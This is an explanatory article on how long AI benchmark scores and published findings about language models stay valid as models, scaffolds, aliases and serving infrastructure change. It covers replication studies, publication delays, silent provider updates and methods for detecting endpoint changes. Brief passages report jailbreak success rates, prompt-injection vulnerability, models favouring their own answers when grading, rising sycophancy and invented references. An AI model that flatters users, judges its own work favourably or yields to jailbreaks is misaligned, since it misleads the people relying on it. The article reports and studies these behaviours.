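# How Long AI Capability Evaluations Stay Valid as Models Change

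## What does a capability score say, and about which system?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair a faulty program or answer a graduate-level chemistry question. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks (its items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use the scores to choose between products. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

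A capability score comes from running one version of a test on one version of a system, on one date. People then repeat the score as a fact about a product, or about AI in general, sometimes long after the developer has replaced the tested version. This causes more trouble now that new models and updates arrive every few weeks.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A GSM8K score is therefore a count of matching answers, and the claim that a model can reason is an interpretation of that count.

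### The system behind the score

A capability score depends on the whole evaluated system: the model version, its settings, its access to tools, and its scaffold. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. Scores also vary with the test version, the scoring rule, the date, and elicitation, which is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do.

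Even a model's name may not identify a fixed system. Providers offer snapshots, which are versions they promise not to change, and aliases, which are names they can switch to a different snapshot without any action by the user. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, for example, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. Google Cloud has offered aliases that move automatically to the latest stable Gemini model. Users can't rely on the form of a name to tell the two apart. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) fixed, but it may still change the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

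The scaffold, or the software around a model, can affect a score more than the choice between leading models. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the 4.9 points between the best and worst of six leading models in the standardised scaffold. Scaffolding also overlaps with elicitation, because developers can raise a model's score by optimising the software around it. In another case that Zhang and colleagues cite, developers did this with GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model.

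The setup matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports an experiment that varied the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but chance could explain that spread on such a short test. The choice of company hosting an openly available model made a clearer difference, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI scored as failures in that experiment. Two scores under the same benchmark's name also don't always cover the same items. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems.

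Hardware can also change the score of an agent, which is a model that acts through a scaffold over many steps. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and varied only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with strict limits. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent attempt solutions that needed more memory, which in effect made the test easier.

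Whether all this spoils a comparison depends on what someone wants to compare. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 task attempts from 22 agent benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is S / (S + N), where S is the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, and N is the variance from anything else that could reorder them. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A good fit between one model and one scaffold counts towards S for a buyer choosing a complete system, but towards N for a researcher ranking models. Longer tests give the researcher little extra reliability, because that part of N shrinks only when testers add scaffolds. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. The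 nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all the data had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for any single benchmark are rough.

### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a model can do under good elicitation, while behaviour is what it does on a given prompt. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay written during a 2023 dispute about whether the model had deteriorated, explains that a model with a capability may or may not display it in response to a particular prompt. Later training can bring a capability out or suppress it. Users whose prompts stop working may not care whether the capability or the behaviour has changed, but evaluators have to, because they observe only behaviour and must infer capability from it.

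A success under controlled conditions shows that the model has the capability, at least for that item, but a failure may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt or stopped too early. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the best scores over repeated trials came from answers that the models were unlikely to give, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on a given try. Whether such a model "can" do the task depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One success in a hundred may be enough to worry someone assessing a dangerous skill, but it is useless to someone buying accounting software.

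### Validity belongs to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues use "validity" to mean the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a proposed use, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. They quote a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Not every measurement theorist accepts this definition, but it suits AI benchmarks well because developers, journalists and regulators draw very different conclusions from the same score.

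Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the abstract quality it is claimed to measure. GPQA accuracy is good evidence of how well a model answers multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that it is much weaker evidence of general reasoning, since nobody had shown that GPQA scores track other measures of reasoning or that they separate reasoning from memorised knowledge.

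External validity concerns whether a result holds under other conditions, including later ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how far coding agents could improve a piece of starting code. The agents' gains were two thirds smaller on a later year than on the year they had tuned on.

Benchmark designers often leave such questions open. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search, a language model and a manual check to find 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark, which 29 expert reviewers then coded. Almost every paper had a weakness. While 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers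 offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because, in a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers each coded, the reviewers agreed moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Its eight recommendations range from defining the phenomenon to analysing errors. The one most relevant to ageing is that designers should prepare for contamination, a model's exposure to test items or their answers, by keeping some items private.

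### One result, four claims

Suppose that on 1 March a tester gives 500 bookkeeping tasks to a snapshot called Model A, running in a plain scaffold with a spreadsheet tool. Model A completes 310, or 62%. People make all four of the following claims based on results like this.

To support the claim "this snapshot scored 62% on this test", evaluators need a full record of the system they tested and a check that the scoring worked. Repeated runs would show how much the score varies by chance. Extending the claim even to similar tasks outside the 500 in the test requires statistics. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. If the 500 tasks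 are a random sample from such a population, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 58% to 66%.

The claim "this product can do bookkeeping" is about a product that probably has a different scaffold from the tester's, and that may use a model alias where the tester used a snapshot. Supporting that claim requires testing the product itself on its customers' records and deciding what success rate counts as being able to do the job. Results from the bare model are a poor substitute. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that the order of the agents flipped when the underlying model changed, and that moving to a newer model helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped the others.

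If the claim "current AI can do bookkeeping" means that at least one existing system can, good evidence about one product is enough, as long as the claim is dated. If it means that AI systems in general can, the tester needs results from a range of models. In both cases, "bookkeeping" now refers to an occupation, so someone must also show that the 500 tasks cover what bookkeepers do.

*"AI cannot do the remaining 38%."* This claim is the hardest of the four to support. The tester would first have to inspect the 190 failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a missing capability, since unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer can each cause a failure. Infrastructure errors can too, and Anthropic's engineers at first lost as many as 6% of their Terminal-Bench tasks to them.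 After removing such cases, the tester would have to retry the rest with better prompts, more tools and a larger budget, and then with other models. A second system that also scored 62% might fail on different tasks. If its failures were independent of Model A's, both would fail on only about 14% of the tasks (0.38 × 0.38). Real failures overlap more than this because some tasks are hard for every model, but the two scores alone don't show how much more.

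### How a true result goes stale

Suppose the tester made no mistakes. The result can still stop supporting what people use it for, in four ways.

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the name, so a score from April describes the earlier version. Scaffolds also change. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, therefore does not test inside commercial products, because nobody can reproduce an old score after the product is updated.

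Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 as separate snapshots, so a result for Opus 4.6 stays true of that model after the later ones are released. Once a better model arrives, however, it is misleading to cite that result as the best that Claude, or AI, can do.

The test itself can become less informative over time. Once its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Bean and colleagues think this has probably happened to GSM8K, because models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. A test can also become saturated, meaning the leading models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. An earlier score of 62% on that test is still correct, but a new score of 97% does little to show which leading model is better.

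A claim that a system is "better than bookkeepers" depends on a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same items. That baseline can become outdated. If bookkeepers start to work with AI tools, a baseline from people working without those tools no longer describes the profession, even though the original measurements are still correct.

New releases affect positive and negative findings differently. One well-checked success is enough to show that a model can do X, and no later release can make that finding false. The finding can still mislead if the provider withdraws the model or changes the product, and it can turn out to have been wrong from the start if the model had been exposed to the answers. It also depends on describing X accurately. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that limits unrelated to a competence can hide it, and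 that shallow shortcuts can produce high accuracy without it. The claim that a model answered a set of grammar questions correctly may therefore remain valid even if the claim that it understands grammar turns out to be wrong.

The claim "models cannot do X" covers every model, scaffold, prompt and budget, including those nobody has tried, so testing alone cannot establish it. A single counterexample refutes it, and each new release may provide one. Evaluators can show that specific, named systems failed at X on a given date after a stated amount of effort, and that finding remains true when new models are released.

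## How long do published findings about AI models stay true?

Any new release can overturn a claim about what AI models cannot do. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University tried to find out how likely an older paper's claims are to have failed already. They took 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and repeated the experiments on 20 newer models. Almost half of the findings had largely disappeared.

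### Fifty findings, twenty newer models

Eight developers released the 20 models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size, and only some had weights that anyone can download. The 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), who covered the study for the Russian magazine *TechInsider*. Their topics range from cultural biases to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

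For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on the newer models and expressed the result as a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They then fitted a trend line for e against model release date and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. They classified a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained on that date (e ≤ 0.2). They also estimated how long after publication each expired finding crossed that threshold.

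By this rule, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted, and 3 (6%) had become stronger.

Most of the expired findings describe failures at tasks with a right answer. Older models miscounted the letters in a word, made mistakes in arithmetic in bases other than ten, overlooked facts in the middle of long documents, and gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. A few other effects faded, such as a tendency to leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English. One finding reversed. Models once preferred abstracts written by AI, but the fitted trend now shows the opposite preference.

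The weakened findings include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A. Newer models still have some trouble with questions that require combining two facts, and they are still somewhat vulnerable to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model will read.

The findings that persisted or grew stronger mostly concern preferences and judgment. Models favour their own output when they grade answers, and this bias has increased. They have also become more inclined to praise whatever the user seems to prefer, and worse at picking random numbers evenly. This may be because developers can train a model towards the right answer in arithmetic, whereas the right amount of praise is harder to define.

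The differences between research topics are much less clear, because the groups are small and differ from the overall rates by only one or two findings. Five of nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). At the overall rate of 44%, about four and five would have expired. Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened, compared with an expected two.

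Gubailovsky reports that expired findings had lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The 16-month average shouldn't be used to predict how long a new finding will last, because it excludes every finding that still holds, and a finding from late 2025 could be included only if it expired in less than a year.

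### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then tried to find every work cited in the 84 reviews, which contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, although some still did.

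A fifth of 55% is 11%, so this finding would count as expired even if new models still invented one reference in ten. Any careful author would still check the list at that rate. "Expired" therefore means that most of the original effect has gone, though the problem may still matter.

The result varied by model even in the original paper, where GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. On Queen and Zou's scale, the effect had lost about two thirds of its strength before the paper came out.

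Progress after that was uneven. Tech.co's *Study* reports that in an experiment at Deakin University, ChatGPT invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%) in six reviews on mental health topics. The model was GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4. PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two thirds of AI generated citations are fabricated* adds that the team analysed only one output per prompt. The topics and prompts differed from those of Walters and Wilder, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

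Meanwhile, invented references were becoming more common in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result, because the number of fake references in print also depends on which models authors used, how many authors used them and whether they checked the output. It can therefore rise even while the best models improve.

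Walters and Wilder were also right, since their result still holds for GPT-3.5. People took a broader claim from the paper, that ChatGPT makes up most of its references. That claim has expired, and the paper's own GPT-4 result already contradicted it. In general, a verdict of "expired" counts against a claim about LLMs as a class, which may come from the paper itself or only from its readers.

### How far to trust the verdicts

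Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which aren't typical of the whole literature. Even if the 50 had been a random sample, the 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Choosing famous findings probably also biases the result, because developers read about famous failures and fix them. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". A flaw that nobody at these companies has heard of could last longer.

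Highly cited papers may also overstate the original effect, because dramatic results attract citations and are sometimes partly luck. Repeating such an experiment would tend to give a smaller effect even on the original model, which lowers e even if models haven't improved. Queen and Zou did run reproduction checks, but e still compares the new models with the published figure.

Reusing the original setup makes the comparison fairer because every model gets the same test, but newer models may have seen the answers in training. They may give the right number of r's in "strawberry", for example, without being any better at counting letters. Such contamination matters less for the invented references, since a model can't pass that test by memorizing one answer.

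Queen and Zou point out that the trend lines also hide differences between models, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some of them. Suppose that, of the five recent models that determine where a line ends, four no longer show the effect and the fifth shows it at 80% of its original strength. The average is 16%, so the finding has expired, but anyone who uses the fifth model still has most of the original problem. The estimated lifetimes are also limited by the panel's start date of July 2024. If an effect from a 2023 paper had vanished before then, its expiry date comes from the fitted line and not from any model in the panel.

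A finding can also stay true while its details change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, having models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. When providers retired models, the successors had the same bias, but its size and form were significantly different. The first audit was therefore still good evidence a year later that such models are biased, but a correction based on its numbers would have been wrong.

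### How old are the models in published papers?

Findings also age before they are published. In April 2026, the journal *PLOS One* published an article on designing life science assessments, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, found in the methods section that all the AI answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Turner thought the study was sound and noted that its authors acknowledge the limitation, but he objected to drawing conclusions about generative AI in 2026 from a model that was almost two years old.

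Peer review explains only a small part of that delay. *PLOS One* received the manuscript in December 2025, when GPT-4o was about 19 months old, and published it four months later.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 journal articles, preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and other publications that evaluated LLMs. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the publication's appearance online. The median was 474 days, or 15.6 months. Gabashvili also checked whether the model's developer had released a successor by the time the publication appeared.

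| Year of publication | Median age of newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The low figures for 2023 are partly unavoidable, because few chatbot models were old enough to be a year out of date. The change from 2025 to 2026 is more informative. The median age fell slightly, but a larger share of papers came out after a successor model had been released. The oldest tenth of cases involved models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026. A successor's release doesn't prove that a paper's result has changed, since the newer model may do no better on the same task.

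Of the 1,845 publications in the sample, 1,426 are related to health, and their median is 14.2 months. Gabashvili cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues, which found the same median and reported that newer model releases were available for 94% of the papers. Some papers appear after the provider has withdrawn the model, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts such cases.

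Gabashvili measured delays before and after submission for the 545 journal articles with usable submission dates. The median age of the newest model studied was 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. Of the 538 articles whose models had an identifiable successor, 494 (92%) were published after the successor's release. For 398 (74%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, so even same-day publication would have come after it.

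The data don't show why authors submit so late. Choosing an older model, getting ethical approval, running the study, writing it up and being turned down by another journal could all contribute. Gabashvili found no significant sign that models were older at submission in studies with human assessors or more complex designs, though information on the assessors was missing for most of the sample.

People outside research change models much faster. Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported in November 2026 that most of its AI traffic goes to models less than two months old, and it put their half-life at six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*). Vercel's customers are software developers, who probably switch sooner than hospitals or schools. Even so, the typical paper in Gabashvili's sample tested a model more than seven times as old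 as the ones these developers mostly use.

Researchers also move between models faster than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) used citations in 108,514 papers to track how scientists adopted 62 models as research tools, and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak. With each later release year, lifespans were 23% shorter and models reached peak use in 27% less time. Models from 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half. The method may explain part of this trend, because the data stop at the end of 2025 and the analysis has to leave out models whose use was still rising, which removes the slowest risers among recent models. Trišović reports that the result held under different minimum model ages.

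### What should researchers publish, and how?

People with opposite views of this problem have used the same experiment as an example. In the Oxford University study, people acted out medical scenarios and asked a chatbot for help, and many failed to identify a relevant condition. Axios cited the study in February 2026 as a case of research falling behind, because it had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had made the same criticism. But the computer scientist Ehud Reiter called the study one of the best papers he had read recently.

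Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that some results lose their value as models age, while others stay useful. In a study of three chatbots, users of GPT-4o identified at least one relevant condition in 42–54% of cases, compared with 34–40% for users of Command R+. Reiter thinks this ranking has little value because it doesn't predict which of the two companies' current models is better. The best score is more useful because it shows how close the problem was to being solved. People who used no chatbot did better than all three chatbot groups, with 55–67%.

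Reiter is most interested in a weakness the three models shared. Each did much better when the researchers gave it the scenario directly than when a person had to explain the situation. So the models had enough medical knowledge but had trouble getting the relevant information from a conversation. He thinks qualitative findings like this stay true much longer than scores do, and that comparisons between prompts go out of date in the same way as comparisons between models.

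Queen and Zou's results only partly support Reiter. Many models once miscounted letters and overlooked facts in the middle of long documents, but newer models no longer share these failures. Models from the same period tend to have similar designs and training data, so three of them failing together is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than three independent failures. The Oxford result may hold for longer because it depends partly on how patients describe their symptoms, which doesn't change with a new release, though a later model could ask better follow-up questions. Reiter says only that nobody should assume an improvement without experimental data. Rankings are still useful in the short term, for instance to a hospital that has to choose a product this month.

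Cognitive scientists had a similar discussion two years earlier. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) observed that many papers in the field drew conclusions from whatever models were available at the time, and asked whether those conclusions would become obsolete along with the models. It suggested giving priority to research whose results would last more than a few months. To do this, researchers could state a hypothesis about LLMs in general, fix their prompts and analysis in advance, and run the experiment on the next model released. If the effect appears there too, that is at least some evidence that it isn't specific to one model. Facchini similarly recommends auditing classes of models instead of single ones.

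Turner advises researchers to post a preprint before peer review, and perhaps to skip peer review if their results would be stale by the first round of revisions. He overstates the urgency. He writes in his subtitle that most claims fail "a few months after publication", but Queen and Zou give 15 months, and they reach "most" only by including claims that had weakened. Gabashvili's figures also indicate a limit to how much preprints can help. The newest model in a preprint had a median age of 218 days, compared with 504.5 days in a journal article, but much of that gap existed before submission. Gabashvili compared the models' ages when preprints were posted and when journals received manuscripts. After adjusting for the year and for how the search had found each paper, Gabashvili found that the preprints' models were 109 days younger. In a fuller analysis that also accounted for the particular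 model and the discipline, there was no significant difference between the two formats. Teams that post preprints may work faster or choose newer models.

Gabashvili proposes that researchers release model identifiers, evaluation dates, code and outputs as soon as they have them, and publish the reviewed article later. Papers would also give the date of the last evaluation, so that readers could tell whether the authors chose an old model deliberately or waited a long time to publish. That distinction is important for replication, which often requires an old model. Gabashvili warns that treating a model's newness as a mark of quality would discourage such work.

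Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves". Finlayson agrees that AI research can have "a very short shelf life", but points out that AI companies benefit from academic criticism without doing that research themselves. A paper that leads a company to fix a flaw has been useful, even though its finding no longer holds.

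Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication together removed only a fraction of the invented references. Spotting a fake reference is a clerical task, though, and peer reviewers may do better at questioning a study's design. Queen and Zou posted their study online on 2 November 2026, 33 days after the date at which they had read values off their trend lines. Few journals could have published it that quickly, but a reviewer might have asked how much the 44% depends on the choice of findings and on setting the threshold at a fifth.

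## Does a model stay the same under the same name, and can outsiders tell?

OpenAI announced its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept the same name. But providers often change models without telling users. Someone who tested a model in March then has no sign that the result may no longer apply to the model of the same name in June.

Software developers mostly use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the provider's servers. An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how providers disclose changes, the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using, which makes published evaluations less informative about deployed systems.

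### How a model changes under one name

The most drastic way to change a model under the same name is to redirect the name to another model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts openly available models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the switch from outside, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed it.

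A provider can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

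Quantization saves memory and money by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on accuracy across 25,282 benchmark questions. Cutting the weights of Llama-3.1 8B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 40.7%, while some 8-bit versions were as accurate as the original. The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against the original's 57.2%, but most of that loss seems to have come from a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when the team tested the same files in another program.

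In cases like the last one, the provider may believe that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore distinguishes substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another, from drift within a single named model. Even a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 could drift.

### Two sets of faults at Anthropic

Outsiders rarely learn the details of such changes, but Anthropic has published two unusually full accounts. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of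 Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some users had far more trouble than others.

The second fault started on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it affected two other models.

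None of these faults involved a new model or a new name. Their effects depended on where the customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon could have received different answers because one used Anthropic's API and the other used Google's cloud service.

Anthropic was running evaluations throughout, but they didn't capture the problem users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a task. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. According to Anthropic's customer incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the causes by 12 September. Anthropic published the technical explanation on 17 September,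 six weeks after the first fault began.

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers changes to products, not the API. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

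The last change, made on 16 April, added a line to Claude Code's system prompt asking the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

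During those seven weeks, an evaluator testing Opus 4.6 through the API could have correctly reported no change, even though users of the model in Claude Code were right to complain.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Similar complaints were already common in the spring of 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. They asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. They also gave the models 100 sensitive questions they were supposed to refuse, 50 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 467 visual puzzles.

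| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Direct answers to sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Direct answers to the same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code that LeetCode accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

Both models improved by about two percentage points on the visual puzzles, but the result for prime numbers got most of the attention. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in answers that averaged 821 characters. In June, its answers averaged four characters, and in the paper's example it replied "No".

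The study showed how much moving an alias from one snapshot to the next could affect a program that used it. It didn't uncover a hidden change, because OpenAI had openly listed the two versions of each model as separate snapshots.

Within days, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. They added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. On their test, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The models' accuracy on primes had changed so much because their usual guess had changed.

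They also looked at the reasoning in the March answers. GPT-4 correctly listed the divisors to try, but didn't do any of the divisions before answering that none of them divided the number. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version skipped these steps even when told to think step by step, but they thought little was lost, since the steps hadn't contained a real check.

They objected to the programming result because Chen and colleagues had counted an answer as a success only if LeetCode accepted all of it. The June versions put extra quotation marks around the code, which stopped it from running, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

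Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper had found a change in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers fine-tune models regularly. They therefore expected capabilities to stay largely the same while behaviour varied.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper to include composite numbers, and in that version GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer will score 50%, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description well. The March figure is much too high to fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of composites may explain the difference. A model that can reject 15,555 because it ends in 5, but can't work out that 17,947 is 131 × 137,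 would do well on an ordinary list of numbers and badly on theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the same prompt produced very different answers three months later and that GPT-4 stopped following a common instruction. A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have had a real failure in June. But the original paper doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming or mathematics in general, and Matei Zaharia, one of its authors, confirmed that they weren't accusing OpenAI of degrading it on purpose. The argument about pre-training applies only to changes made by fine-tuning, but heavy quantization and serving faults can lower a model's accuracy without any training.

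### Detecting a change from outside

The obvious way to check an endpoint is to run a benchmark on it repeatedly, but this is expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day in 2025 and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper methods test whether the output has changed in any way, not whether the answers are correct.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it knows. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, because the servers handle many users' requests together and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues deal with that variation by comparing averages:

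1. Send the single letter "x" to the endpoint, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request to build up two samples, for example one from yesterday and one from today.
3. Calculate each token's average log probability in each sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
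4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and recalculate S. If shuffled data almost never give a value as high as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

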